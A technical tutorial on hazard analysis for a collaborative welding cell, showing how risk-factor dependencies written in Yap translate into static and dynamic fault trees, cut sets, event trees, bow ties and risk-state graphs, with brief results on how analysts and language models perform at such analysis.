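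The test also works on a design that has never had an accident. In *OHA of a Pressure Tank*, the imagined accident is a rupture, and the analysis finds that a rupture requires excess pressure for a certain length of time. This holds only because the analysis leaves out breaches from outside, such as sabotage, which could rupture the tank without excess pressure.

### The welding cell in Yap

In Yap, the modeller writes each link inside the entry for one of its factors. This is an abridged version of Gleirscher's entries for HRW and RT, with the descriptions reworded:

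```
HRW desc "operator and robot both at the bench"
    requires (HW)
    prevents (HC)
    mitPreventsMit (HS,HC);
RT  desc "arm makes contact with operator"
    requiresNOf (1|HRW,HS,HC)
    mitPreventsMit (RC);
```

Reading each line aloud as a full sentence, including its timing, is a cheap way to find problems.

**HRW requires HW** means "Before the operator and the robot are both at the bench, the operator's arm is already there." This fits a robot that arrives while the operator is working, but not an operator who reaches in while the robot is handling a workpiece, which is the case Gleirscher uses to explain how the sensors detect HRW. If HW means that the robot is away from the bench, HW is never active before HRW in the second case, and the model leaves out one of the two ways the danger can begin.

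**HRW prevents HC** means "While the operator and the robot are both at the bench, nobody can get dangerously close to the welding spot." Saying "nobody" assumes that there is only one operator.

**HRW's mitigation prevents the mitigation of HS and HC.** "While the controller is responding to the shared bench, it cannot carry out its responses to a person in the safeguarded area or near the welding spot." The keyword doesn't specify how long the block lasts. If it lasts only for the step in which HRW becomes mitigated, it just keeps two responses from starting at the same time. If it lasts for as long as HRW stays mitigated, an operator could step from the bench into the safeguarded area with the welder on, and the controller could not mitigate HS until HRW became inactive.

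**RT requires at least one of HRW, HS and HC.** This means that the arm can touch the operator only if the operator was sharing the bench, in the safeguarded area or near the welding spot just before. One counterexample is an operator who brushes against the arm after the robot has stopped. HRW is then mitigated, not active, so the model rules out the contact. That may be acceptable if RT means only contact with a moving arm, but then the description of RT should specify a moving arm. A more serious problem arises if "active" means that the sensors have detected the danger. The rule would then exclude contact with an operator whom the sensors missed, when the safety controller can't help.

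In the last line, RT's mitigation blocks RC's. This line has no effect in a model without mitigations for these two factors, such as the one by Gleirscher and Calinescu.

### What to record with each link

A line of Yap contains the dependency but not the reason for it. The last step of a Why-Because Analysis is to record what the analysts did and why, and this step runs alongside all the others. For a dependency, the record should include the evidence, the author and the situation in which the dependency holds.

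The written record should also distinguish assumptions from requirements. Gleirscher and colleagues use dependencies both as assumptions about parts of the world that the engineer doesn't control and as requirements on the parts that the engineer does. The engineer has to correct the model if an assumption turns out to be false, but has to correct the machine if it violates a requirement.

| Link | Type | Evidence needed | Situation | Possible counterexample |
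|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRW requires HW | Assumption | Exact definitions of both factors | The operator reaches in first | The robot is already at the bench |
| HRW prevents HC | Assumption | Layout of the cell and staffing rules | One operator | A colleague comes to help |
| HRW's mitigation blocks those of HS and HC | Requirement | Controller design, with a reason for the priority | The response to HRW is under way | The operator moves from the bench towards the welder |
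| RT requires HRW, HS or HC | Assumption | Reach of the arm and a complete list of access routes | The arm is moving | Contact from a position outside all three factors |

Gleirscher wrote all four in the 2020 Yap model. In a working project, the record should also name whoever checked the link, ideally someone with different knowledge. *OHA of a Pressure Tank* recommends a team of domain experts, who know the physical system in detail, and safety analysts, who know how to run the analysis.

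### Typical mistakes

"Requires" and "causes" are easy to mix up in Yap because "requires" goes in the entry for the later factor and "causes" in the entry for the earlier one. An engineer who knows that contact with the arm often starts at the shared bench may write "HRW causes RT", which would mean that the arm touches the operator every time they share the bench, with no time for the robot to stop. Writing "HRW requires RT" is just as wrong, because the operator and the robot could then share the bench only after the arm had touched the operator somewhere else.

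The car table by Gleirscher and colleagues contains a doubtful "requires" of this kind. For manual driving, it lists both "misfiring airbag causes loss of control" and "loss of control requires misfiring airbag", although drivers also lose control for other reasons. The same table gives loss of control a low but nonzero likelihood in a car with no airbag, where the "requires" would make it impossible. Gleirscher and colleagues point out that "causes" alone leaves room for causes outside the model, so it is the better choice here.

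Another mistake is to lose a precondition when copying a table into code. In the table for the robot gripper, a failed grip requires either a slippery gripper or a mistaken release. In the Yap script, Gleirscher and colleagues treat the mistaken release as the same factor as the failed grip, and keep only the slippery gripper as a precondition. A slippery gripper requires a wet one, so the script excludes the case where a software fault makes a dry gripper drop its load.

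### How far analysts agree

Even careful analysts draw different links. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports an experiment in which 30 safety and ergonomics practitioners analysed the fatal 2018 collision between an Uber automated test vehicle and a pedestrian. After training, they used AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and AcciNet, three methods for mapping how causes at different levels of an organisation combine. They used each method twice, four weeks apart, with an hour each time. The researchers gave them the contributory factors (37 for AcciMap), so differences could not arise because someone missed a factor in the accident report.

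The correlations were positive but weak to moderate for all three methods. In the comparison between analysts, which covered 10 of the 30, STAMP-CAST did significantly better than the other two. The task may explain part of this difference, because participants drew the relationships freely with AcciMap, but with STAMP-CAST they classified 17 factors in a control structure that already contained the controllers and their connections.

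The same paper cites a healthcare study by Igene, Johnson and Long (2022), in which three teams used AcciMap and identified 15, 31 and 21 links. If each link were a constraint in a risk model, the three models would exclude very different sets of accidents. Fixed modelling steps may reduce this variation. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that STPA results depend heavily on how the analyst draws the control structure, and its developers found that step-by-step instructions for drawing it helped them organise their own thinking. They did not test whether different analysts following the instructions reach the same result.

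Another option is to combine several people's work. In *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, individual participants did poorly compared with an expert analysis, but their pooled results were significantly better. However, pooling collects false alarms along with correct findings, a risk noted in the Uber study. A false alarm in a list of hazards mostly means extra work, but false alarms are worse for dependencies because merging two analysts' constraints keeps the mistakes of both. It is safer to pool the factors and candidate links, and to adopt a link only if the analysts have looked for counterexamples together and agree on it.

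### Help from language models

Language models can produce candidate dependencies quickly. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, present free software that uses language models to fill in and keep track of an STPA. They tested it on STPA models that engineers and researchers had built for real systems, and report that the language models completed the tasks with high accuracy and saved engineers time. This is encouraging for collecting candidates, but it is weaker evidence for using language models to decide which ones to accept, because analysts' own models differ and because completing an STPA is a different task from deciding whether one factor is strictly necessary for another.

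*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes using language models for a self-validating hazard analysis based on STPA. If the same model suggests a link and validates it, both steps may miss the same errors. An engineer can reduce this risk by asking a different model, or a colleague, only for counterexamples. The record for each link suggested by a model should name the model and the person who accepted the link.

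## Drawing the dependencies as a fault tree

Once analysts agree on the links, they can draw the ones that lead to a particular accident as a fault tree, which brings together links that Yap spreads over several entries. They can then use simple algebra to find the smallest combinations of events that cause the accident. Drawing the tree requires an extra assumption, because most links in the welding cell give conditions that are necessary for an accident, whereas a fault tree treats its conditions as sufficient.

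### Events and gates

The accident under analysis is the top event. Rausand (2005) advises analysts to define it by what happens, where and when. For RT, this could be "the moving robot arm touches the operator in the welding cell during normal production". Without "during normal production", the tree would also have to cover the arm touching a technician who is repairing it.

Basic events are at the bottom of the tree, where the analyst stops looking for further causes. Intermediate events are between the basic events and the top event, and gates connect the levels. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, list the first four gates below as standard and the NOT gate as an extension.

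| Gate | The output occurs if | Example from the welding cell |
|---|---|---|
| AND | all inputs occur | The operator and the robot are both at the bench |
| OR | at least one input occurs | The robot is moving or the welder is active |
| k-of-n (voting) | at least k of the n inputs occur | At least two of HRW, HS and HC are active |
| INHIBIT | the input occurs while a stated condition holds | The operator reaches in, on condition that the robot is at the bench |
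| NOT | the input does not occur | HRW is not active |

A voting gate is equivalent to an AND gate when it requires all of its inputs (n-of-n) and to an OR gate when it requires only one (1-of-n). An INHIBIT gate has the same logic as a two-input AND gate, but analysts use it to distinguish a background condition from the faults.

Every event in the tree either occurs or doesn't, but a risk factor has three phases. The analyst has to count "active" as occurring and both "inactive" and "mitigated" as not occurring. A static tree of this kind therefore cannot show recovery or the order in which events happen.

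### From relations to gates

Gleirscher matches "requires" with the AND gate and "requires at least one" with the OR gate. The other relations fit the same scheme, but the last two columns of the table show a problem with the scheme.

| Relation in the risk model | Gate for A | What the relation means | What the gate means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A requires B and C | AND | If A, then B and C | If B and C, then A |
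| A requires at least one of B, C and D | OR | If A, then B, C or D | If B, C or D, then A |
| A requires at least two of B, C and D | 2-of-3 | If A, then at least two of them | If at least two of them, then A |
| B prevents A | INHIBIT, with the condition "not B" | If B, then not A | If the input occurs without B, then A |
| B causes A | OR, with B as one input | If B, then A | If B, then A |

Drawing "requires" as a fault tree reverses the direction of the implication. In Gleirscher's formula for a fault tree, the basic events imply the top event, whereas in the definition of "requires", the accident implies its preconditions. Neither implication follows from the other. An AND or OR gate correctly translates "requires" only if the list of causes is complete and nothing else has to happen. "Causes" keeps its direction, so only the completeness of the list is in doubt.

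*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes the events in a tree as "necessary and sufficient" for the top event. It also notes that a tree does not include every possible fault, only those the analysts consider realistic. Whether the tree is complete is therefore a judgement about the cell that the drawing cannot confirm.

The translation takes five steps:

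1. Write the top event as a full sentence.
2. Look up its links in the risk model and choose the gate from the table.
3. Imagine that the inputs have occurred and the top event has not. If this is possible, add the missing condition.
4. Imagine that the top event has occurred without the inputs. If this is possible, add the missing cause, or an undeveloped event as a placeholder for causes that nobody has analysed yet.
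5. Repeat the procedure for each input that needs a further breakdown.

Rausand asks for the immediate causes at each level of the tree. An analyst who jumps from "the arm touches the operator" straight to "a software fault" is likely to miss other ways the contact could happen.

### The tree for RT

RT (the arm touches the operator) requires at least one of HRW, HS and HC. Step 2 gives an OR gate:

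```
RT  The moving arm touches the operator
└─ OR
   ├─ HRW  Operator and robot are both at the bench
   ├─ HS   Operator is in the safeguarded area
   └─ HC   Operator is close to the welding spot
```

A cut set is a set of basic events that together bring about the top event, and it is minimal if no smaller subset is enough. This tree has three minimal cut sets, {HRW}, {HS} and {HC}, so each danger alone would be enough for contact. That is false, because the tree shows a reasonable "requires" relation as "causes".

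Step 3 repairs this. For contact to happen, part of the operator's body must be in the path of the moving arm, and the protection must fail. The light barrier protects the bench and the range finder protects the area around the welder, but both depend on the same controller. Step 4 adds a placeholder for contact by some other route. One possible result is:

```
RT  The moving arm touches the operator
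└─ OR
   ├─ U  Contact by another route (undeveloped)
   └─ INHIBIT, on condition P: part of the operator's
      │        body is in the path of the moving arm
      └─ OR
         ├─ AND
         │  ├─ HRW
         │  └─ OR
         │     ├─ B  Light barrier misses the operator
         │     └─ L  Controller reacts too late
         └─ AND
            ├─ OR
            │  ├─ HS
            │  └─ HC
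            └─ OR
               ├─ F  Range finder misses the operator
               └─ L  Controller reacts too late (same event)
```

To find the minimal cut sets from the top down, the analyst replaces each gate with its inputs and multiplies out the brackets, as in school algebra. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

1. RT = U ∨ (P ∧ G), where G stands for everything below the INHIBIT gate.
2. G = (HRW ∧ (B ∨ L)) ∨ ((HS ∨ HC) ∧ (F ∨ L)).
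3. Multiplying out G gives six pairs: HRW with B or L, HS with F or L, and HC with F or L.
4. Adding P to each pair, and U on its own, gives seven minimal cut sets: {U}, {P, HRW, B}, {P, HRW, L}, {P, HS, F}, {P, HS, L}, {P, HC, F} and {P, HC, L}.

Sharing the bench is now dangerous only in combination with two other events, which is much closer to how the cell works.

### RC and the trouble with "exactly two"

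Gleirscher and Calinescu give the harsh collision a stricter rule, `RC requiresNOf (2|HRW,HS,HC|2)`. The first 2 is a lower limit and the last 2 an upper limit, which they take to mean that exactly two of the three events must have occurred before RC can. The table compares this rule with RT's and with a version of RC's rule that has no upper limit.

| Active factors | Combinations | RT: at least one | RC: exactly two | RC: at least two |
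|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| One | 3 | possible | impossible | impossible |
| Two | 3 | possible | possible | possible |
| All three | 1 | possible | impossible | possible |

Under the "exactly two" rule, a third danger makes the collision impossible. A tree with this property is non-coherent. In a coherent tree, adding a fault to a set that already brings about the top event can never take the top event away. Trees with only AND, OR, voting and INHIBIT gates over positive events are always coherent, so the upper limit needs NOT gates:

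```
RC  The arm collides harshly with the operator
└─ OR
   ├─ AND: HRW, HS, NOT HC
   ├─ AND: HRW, HC, NOT HS
   └─ AND: HS, HC, NOT HRW
```

The smallest sets of active factors that allow RC are {HRW, HS}, {HRW, HC} and {HS, HC}. A plain 2-of-3 gate has the same minimal cut sets, so an analyst cannot detect the upper limit from this list alone. In a coherent tree, {HRW, HS} means that these two factors are enough whatever else happens, but in the non-coherent tree they are enough only if HC is absent.

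An analyst should therefore query a non-coherent tree differently:

- Have the software list the absent events along with the present ones, as in {HRW, HS, not HC}. Logicians call such a minimal combination a prime implicant.
- Check that the software accepts NOT gates at all. Ruijters and Stoelinga list a fast method for finding cut sets that works only on coherent trees.
- Evaluate the tree with every fault present. If the top event disappears, look for a physical reason.

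Non-coherence can be genuine, as when a power failure also stops the dangerous machine. But Ruijters and Stoelinga note that it often indicates a modelling error, and it is hard to see why a third danger would prevent a collision with the robot arm. The phrase "have occurred" makes the rule even more doubtful, because it includes dangers that occurred one after another. If an operator shares the bench with the robot, then enters the safeguarded area and walks up to the welder, all three dangers have occurred, and the rule would exclude a harsh collision at that point.

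A 2-of-3 gate is the better choice for RC. It also needs the repairs from steps 3 and 4, because two active dangers do not always lead to a collision, just as one does not always lead to a touch.

### How a "prevents" link strikes out cut sets

In the Yap model, HRW prevents HC. If the analyst reads this as a two-way exclusion for a single operator, any cut set that contains both is impossible and can be removed. RT has no such set, so its list of cut sets stays the same. RC loses {HRW, HC} and keeps {HRW, HS} and {HS, HC}, so its logic becomes HS ∧ (HRW ∨ HC).

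The same rule excludes the case with all three factors active, which is the only case where "exactly two" and "at least two" differ. With one operator, the two versions of RC therefore agree. Similarly, a sample tree by Wang and colleagues traces a light that doesn't turn on to "switch closed" or "switch open" through an exclusive OR, a gate whose output is true only when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A switch cannot be both open and closed, so an ordinary OR would give the same result.

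The 2-of-3 gate and the "exactly two" rule give different results if a colleague stands at the running welder while the operator shares the bench with the robot. HRW, HS and HC are then all active, because the welding spot is inside the safeguarded area. The gate allows a harsh collision in this situation, but the rule excludes it. The rule's upper limit makes no difference as long as the single-operator assumption holds, but it leaves a possible accident out of the model when the assumption fails.

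The process model by Gleirscher and Calinescu distinguishes four locations: the table, the shared bench, the cell and the welding spot. If the operator can be in only one of them at a time, {HRW, HS} is impossible too, and only {HS, HC} can still lead to a harsh collision. That pair is possible only if HS stays active when the operator moves from the cell to the welding spot. If HS ended at that point, no pair would remain and RC could never happen in the model.

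Under the one-way reading of "prevents", {HRW, HC} has to stay on the list, because HRW can still begin while HC is active.

An analyst can build the exclusion into the tree by placing HC under an INHIBIT gate with the condition "HRW is not active". However, it is usually better to keep the tree coherent, compute the cut sets, then strike out the impossible ones and record why. If the staffing rules change, the analyst can then restore {HRW, HC} without redrawing the tree.

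Modelling a safeguard that prevents an accident doesn't require a NOT gate either. The RT tree contains "light barrier misses the operator" as an ordinary fault, so the tree stays coherent and the safeguard's failure appears in the list of cut sets.

### Repeated events and large trees

The late controller, L, appears twice in the RT tree but is a single event. Every copy of an event must have the same name, or the software will treat the copies as separate faults. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, a computer has two redundant processing units and fails only if both units fail or the shared bus does. Both units depend on one power supply, which the tree shows under each of them. Losing the power supply alone would bring the computer down while it is in use. If the two copies had different names, the software would treat this system failure as needing two power failures, and the results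 would not show that one is enough.

The analyst also finds repeated events when breaking HS and HC down further. Anyone close to the welding spot is also in the safeguarded area, so every combination that makes up HC includes "in the area" and "welder active", which are enough for HS. In the more detailed tree, each cut set from HC therefore contains a smaller one from HS and is no longer minimal.

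HC is still dangerous, because a person right next to the welder has less time to get away than one at the edge of the area. Reducing a tree to its minimal cut sets removes logical duplicates, including some that an engineer has good reason to watch separately.

When a tree doesn't fit on one page, analysts end a branch at a triangle and continue it on another page under a matching triangle. A diamond marks an event like U that the analyst has deliberately left undeveloped, so readers don't mistake it for a basic event. A voting gate saves space, because one 2-of-3 gate replaces both an OR gate and the three AND gates below it. Branches may share events, but the tree must not contain loops. If two dangers can each lead to the other, the analyst has to cut the loop before drawing the tree, and Stamatelatos and colleagues give guidance on how to do this.

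The number of cut sets can grow much faster than the tree. A single 10-of-20 voting gate has 184,756 minimal cut sets. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe several ways of coping:

- **Working from the bottom up** produces the cut sets of every intermediate event as well, but usually takes more computation than working from the top down.
- **A binary decision diagram** turns the tree into a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each basic event. This is usually faster than algebra, although the order of the questions matters. In one of their examples, the same small tree gives a diagram of 13 nodes in one order and 9 in another.
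- **Stopping at a certain size** leaves out the large cut sets, which are usually unlikely because so many things have to fail together.

In *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026) combine fault trees with attack trees, which show the steps an attacker needs to take. They consider writing large combined trees by hand infeasible and error-prone. In their approach, safety experts and security experts each model their own part, and software joins the parts using the system's components and data flows.

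### Using cut sets in a design

IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* describes minimal cut sets as the most immediately useful result of the analysis. A minimal cut set with one event is a single point of failure. Pekaric and colleagues give a small tree for a drone that crashes into a person. A damaged rotor, a miscalculation or lost control messages can each lead to the crash, so all three are single points of failure. An attacker can also cause the loss of messages by flooding the drone's communication with traffic. The attacker must both find the components that receive messages and generate the traffic, so blocking either step stops the attack.

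In the RT tree, the only single-event cut set is {U}. It represents routes that nobody has analysed, so the first task is to find out whether any exist. L is the next priority because it appears in three of the other six sets. A second, independent range finder would add one event each to {P, HS, F} and {P, HC, F}, since both range finders would have to miss the operator, but it would not change the three sets that contain L. Someone choosing between another sensor and a faster controller can see this without any probabilities, but would need numbers to decide how much each option is worth.

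The same tree also shows how to prevent the accident. A path set is a group of events whose absence guarantees that the top event does not occur. One path set for RT is {U, B, F, L}, because the arm cannot touch even a careless operator if no other route exists, both sensors work and the controller reacts in time. Another is {U, HRW, HS, HC}, but it relies on keeping people and machines apart, which defeats the purpose of a shared cell.

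To find all the path sets, analysts swap the AND and OR gates, replace each fault with its absence and compute the cut sets of the new tree, which Stamatelatos and colleagues call a success tree. Ruijters and Stoelinga state that a k-of-n voting gate becomes (n − k)-of-n in this conversion, but the correct number is n − k + 1. For the 2-of-3 gate in RC, this means two of the three dangers have to be absent. Under the stated rule, ruling out one would be enough, although the other two could still lead to a collision.

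### How well language models reason over fault trees

Wang and colleagues tested how well language models use a fault tree to diagnose faults through conversation. Their benchmark, JFTA-Bench, has 3,130 test cases and 126 trees, which average 140 nodes and cover failures from hospital power cuts to drone crashes. The model receives a tree as structured text and questions a simulated user, who gives vague answers and at some point corrects an earlier statement. The model passes only if it identifies exactly the right set of basic faults. The main comparison used 372 of the cases.

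| Model | All cases passed | With 1–2 faults | With 5 or more faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 70.5% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 65.6% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 56.6% | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.4% | 55.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 34.4% | 24.6% |

All five models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do at the end of 2026. The types of error are more informative. For every model except Qwen3-32B, the most common error was poor planning, such as asking again about a fault that the user had already described. Misreading the structure of the tree accounted for only 7% to 16% of the errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 also did worse when the user made corrections, passing 41.4% of the cases instead of 58.9%.

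Wang and colleagues used an easier test to separate reading the tree from managing the conversation. They gave the models the basic faults and asked only for the paths that connect them to the top event. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 99% of the paths and GPT-5.5 found all of them when the trees were given as text. GPT-5.5 found no correct paths when it was given pictures of the same trees. In a separate trial, it used software tools to crop and enlarge the picture but still reported nodes that were not there.

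DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with text in the benchmark's nested format than with a plain list of nodes and connections, which was about two and a half times as long.

Companies keep their real fault trees confidential, so experts wrote three of the trees, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the rest for experts to review. Neither test involved building a tree from a risk model, computing minimal cut sets or noticing that a tree is non-coherent. For the welding cell, it makes sense to give a language model the tree as text and ask it for missing causes, and to compute the cut sets with ordinary fault tree software.

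## Choosing another diagram when order, barriers or recovery matter

A static fault tree is enough to find the combinations of faults that lead to an accident, but it leaves out several things that matter in the welding cell:

- A light barrier that fails before the operator reaches in has a different effect from one that fails after the robot has stopped.
- After a stop, the operator leaves the bench and work resumes.
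- Two components that rely on each other can each make the other fail.
- While the controller responds to one danger, it may be unable to respond to another.

Analysts often compensate with cautious assumptions. In *Modelling complexity in system safety*, Tolo and Andrews (2025) object that nobody then knows how cautious the result is. Too much caution makes a product less competitive, and too little makes it unsafe. Other diagrams fill some of these gaps but have their own limitations.

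### Dynamic fault trees

A dynamic fault tree keeps the events and gates of a static tree and adds gates that depend on the order of events or the state of other parts. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues, 2019) describes the four added gates in this table.

| Gate | Rule | Closest relation | Example from the welding cell |
|---|---|---|---|
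| Priority-AND | The output occurs only if all inputs occur from left to right | None; an AND with an order | The light barrier fails, and then the operator reaches in |
| Functional dependency | When the trigger occurs, the dependent events occur too | causes | A power failure disables both sensors |
| Spare | Each spare takes over when the part before it fails; the output occurs when all have failed | requires, if the spare cannot fail while switched off | A second range finder starts when the first one fails |
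| Sequence enforcer | The inputs can occur only from left to right; there is no output | requires | HRW can occur only after HW |

Pekaric and colleagues also mention a gate for events that must occur at the same time, and repairable fault trees for systems that people can repair.

In a static tree, an AND gate turns "requires" from a necessary condition into a sufficient one. The sequence enforcer avoids this because, like "requires", it only rules out certain orders. The two differ slightly in timing. For the enforcer, HW must have occurred at some earlier time, whereas for the RiskStructures relation, HW must be active in the state just before.

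A priority-AND gate allows the events to happen in the wrong order, but its output then never occurs. Ghadhab and colleagues use one to model the switch between a car's main path and its fallback path. If the switch breaks first, the car cannot change over when the main path fails. If the main path fails first, a later switch failure does no harm because the car has already changed over. In effect, the gate contains an unlabelled "prevents" link from the early failure of the main path to the failure of the switch.

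Functional dependencies also allow feedback loops, which a static tree does not. A functional dependency passes a failure to another basic event rather than up through the gates, so the failures of three components can trigger one another in a loop while the gates above them still form a tree.

### Cut sequences

When order matters, a list of cut sets is not enough. A minimal cut sequence is a smallest ordered list of events that brings about the top event. Gleirscher lists generating these sequences as one of Yap's functions.

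One cut set in the static tree for RT (the arm touches the operator) was {P, HRW, B}. B means that the light barrier misses the operator, and P means that part of the operator's body is in the path of the moving arm. Three events can occur in 3! = 6 orders. In this branch, P has to come last, because the operator must be at the bench first and a working barrier would have stopped the arm. Two sequences remain:

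1. B, HRW, P: the barrier is already broken when the operator and the robot meet at the bench, so the robot keeps moving.
2. HRW, B, P: the barrier detects the operator and the robot stops, but then the barrier fails.

The second sequence is dangerous only if the robot restarts. Gleirscher and Calinescu specify a reset procedure before the cell restarts after HC, but for HRW they specify only that the robot resumes once the operator has left the bench. If the controller uses the light barrier to detect that the operator has left, a barrier that fails and reports "clear" could restart the robot while the operator's arm is still in the way. An analyst who draws a priority-AND gate with B before HRW would exclude this accident, so it helps to check the restart rule before choosing the gate.

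Dynamic trees still end at the top event, so they don't show how bad the accident is or what happens next. They also need much more computation as events are added, because ten events can occur in 3,628,800 orders. Tolo and Andrews suggest keeping the ordinary tree and building a small separate model only for the events that depend on each other. In one of their examples, three components share a load. When two stop, the third has to carry all of it and is more likely to fail. Their method can represent this without a special gate.

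### A dynamic fault tree of an automated vehicle

Ghadhab and colleagues at BMW and RWTH Aachen University modelled the part of an automated car that perceives the surroundings, plans a path and controls the actuators. This system has to keep working for a short time, such as 10 seconds, after a component fails because the driver may not be ready to take over.

They compared three safety concepts. In the first, three copies of the system work in parallel and a voter rejects a copy that disagrees with the other two. The second has a normal path and a simpler safety path that runs all the time. The third has a main path and a fallback path that stays off until the car needs it. They combined these concepts with different hardware in eight scenarios. The trees had 57 to 114 basic events and 168 to 305 elements in total. The table shows the chance of a system failure within 10,000 operating hours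 for five of the scenarios.

| Scenario | Design | Elements in the tree | States in the analysis | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Three copies and a voter | 233 | 5,377 | 1.6% |
| II | Normal and safety paths on separate computers | 211 | 5,953 | 1.0% |
| IV | Main path with a fallback that is normally off | 170 | 385 | 1.0% |
| V | Normal and safety paths on one computer | 185 | 193 | 6.0% |
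| VIII | As II, with more computers, sensors and actuators | 305 | 5,179,105 | 1.7% |

Scenarios II and V have the same two paths, but failure is six times as likely in V because both paths run on one computer. The dynamic tree shows this difference, which a diagram of the functions alone would not, because its functional dependencies link each computer to everything that runs on it.

The car is equally likely to fail in scenarios II and IV, but it loses some of its functions more often in II. The chance that it has either failed or switched to reduced operation within 10,000 hours is 5.2% in II and 1.6% in IV. Ghadhab and colleagues note that static trees cannot produce most of these measures of reduced operation. They also found that a one-hour limit on driving in reduced operation would hardly change the chance of failure, because the car usually failed without entering reduced operation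 first.

The largest tree produced more than five million states. The software could estimate the reliability to within 1% in 12 seconds by exploring only 206,410 of them.

The failure rates are illustrative and don't describe any BMW system. All eight scenarios average at least 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which is 100 times the limit for the strictest automotive safety level. The results are therefore useful only for comparing designs, and Ghadhab and colleagues warn that even the comparisons depend on the assumed rates.

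### Event trees

An event tree starts with one initiating event and follows what can happen afterwards. Each branching point is a yes-or-no question about a barrier, which can be a device, an automatic response or a procedure. Each complete path ends in an outcome. The definition in *Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) also puts the barriers in a fixed order in time.

This is a small event tree for the shared workbench:

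```
HRW begins
├─ Light barrier detects the operator
│  ├─ Robot stops in time ................ no contact
│  └─ Robot stops too late
│     ├─ Operator pulls back ............. no contact
│     └─ Operator does not pull back ..... RT or RC
└─ Light barrier misses the operator
   ├─ Operator pulls back ................ no contact
   └─ Operator does not pull back ........ RT or RC
```

Three yes-or-no questions have eight combinations of answers, but this tree has only five paths because some answers make later questions irrelevant. For example, if the robot stops in time, it doesn't matter whether the operator pulls back.

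Event trees show "prevents" well, because each barrier's success is a branch leading away from the accident. They show "requires" less directly, through the barriers that must fail before an outcome is possible. The diagram doesn't show why a barrier fails, so two barriers can look independent when they are not.

Tolo and Andrews give an example with two subsystems, G0 and K0, that share a component, X1. G0 always fails if X1 fails, and K0 can fail only if X1 fails. In the terms used for risk factors, K0 requires X1 and X1 causes G0, so K0 can never fail while G0 is working. The event tree still has a branch for this case, and multiplying the separate probabilities of the two subsystems would give that impossible outcome a positive frequency.

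Event trees also cannot return to an earlier point, so if the robot stops, restarts and meets the operator again, the analyst has to start a new tree.

### The shared bench as a bow tie

A bow-tie diagram joins a simple fault tree to a simple event tree. The hazard is in the middle, with its causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Barriers are drawn on the connecting lines. Those on the left should prevent the hazard, and those on the right should prevent or limit harm.

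Gleirscher and Calinescu sort safety measures for industrial robots by stage, which makes it easier to place them as barriers. Fences and interlocks belong on the left of the diagram because they prevent hazards. A monitored stop, which prevents an accident once the hazard exists, belongs on the right, along with limits on the robot's power and force, which make an impact less severe.

This bow tie covers HRW and its two main consequences:

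```
CAUSES                              HAZARD                    CONSEQUENCES

Robot arrives while
operator is working ──[interlock]──┐       ┌──[stop]───────────────── RT
                                   ├─ HRW ─┤
Operator reaches in ──[warning]────┘       └──[stop]──[force limit]── RC
while robot is working
```

The interlock, added for this example, would keep the robot away from the bench while the operator's arm is there. The cell itself responds to an operator at the bench by limiting the robot's force when it brings a workpiece. This force limit is on the right because, although it takes effect before HRW begins, it doesn't prevent HRW and only makes a collision less harsh.

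The controller applies the force limit when the robot arrives at an occupied bench, but not necessarily when the operator reaches in later, so this barrier may work for only one of the two causes. A bow tie cannot show this difference because every line passes through the same point in the middle.

Bow ties are easy to explain to people who work in the cell because each barrier is a visible "prevents" link. But the stop and the force limit look like separate barriers even though one controller operates both. Each bow tie also covers only one hazard, so this one can't show the rule that HRW prevents HC.

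### The same stretch as a graph of risk states

In a risk-state graph, each node is a risk state, and each arrow is an event that changes a factor's phase. This suits the cell's safety supervisor. According to *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021), the supervisor detects a critical event, brings the cell into a safe state and then resumes the task.

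Here is the graph for HRW and RT:

```
              meet at the bench          contact
 all clear ─────────────────────► HRW ─────────────► HRW and RT
     ▲                            │ ▲
     │                       stop │ │ robot moves by mistake
     │                            ▼ │
     └────────────────────── HRW mitigated
        operator has left
```

HRW has three phases and RT has two, because RT has no mitigation, so there are six possible combinations. The graph contains only four. The other two would need the arm to touch the operator while HRW is inactive or mitigated. No arrow leaves the accident, because *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* treats accidents as final states.

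The two diagrams represent the same links differently:

| Link | In the bow tie | In the risk-state graph |
|---|---|---|
| RT requires HRW | The only line to RT comes from HRW | The only arrow to RT comes from HRW |
| The stop prevents RT | A box on the line from HRW to RT | No arrow from "HRW mitigated" to RT |
| The stop can come too late | Not shown | Two arrows leave HRW, one to the stop and one to contact |
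| The danger can return | Not shown | An arrow from "HRW mitigated" back to HRW |

The "prevents" link is easy to see in the bow tie, but in the graph it is a missing arrow, which readers tend to overlook. It helps to list the excluded steps next to the graph.

The graph is better for finding mitigations that interfere with each other. If HRW's mitigation blocks the response to HS for as long as HRW stays mitigated, an operator who steps from the bench into the safeguarded area reaches a state with no arrow to "HS mitigated". Unless the operator leaves the area, the controller can respond to HS only after it makes HRW inactive by returning the robot to normal operation. The robot could therefore start moving while the operator is still in the area.

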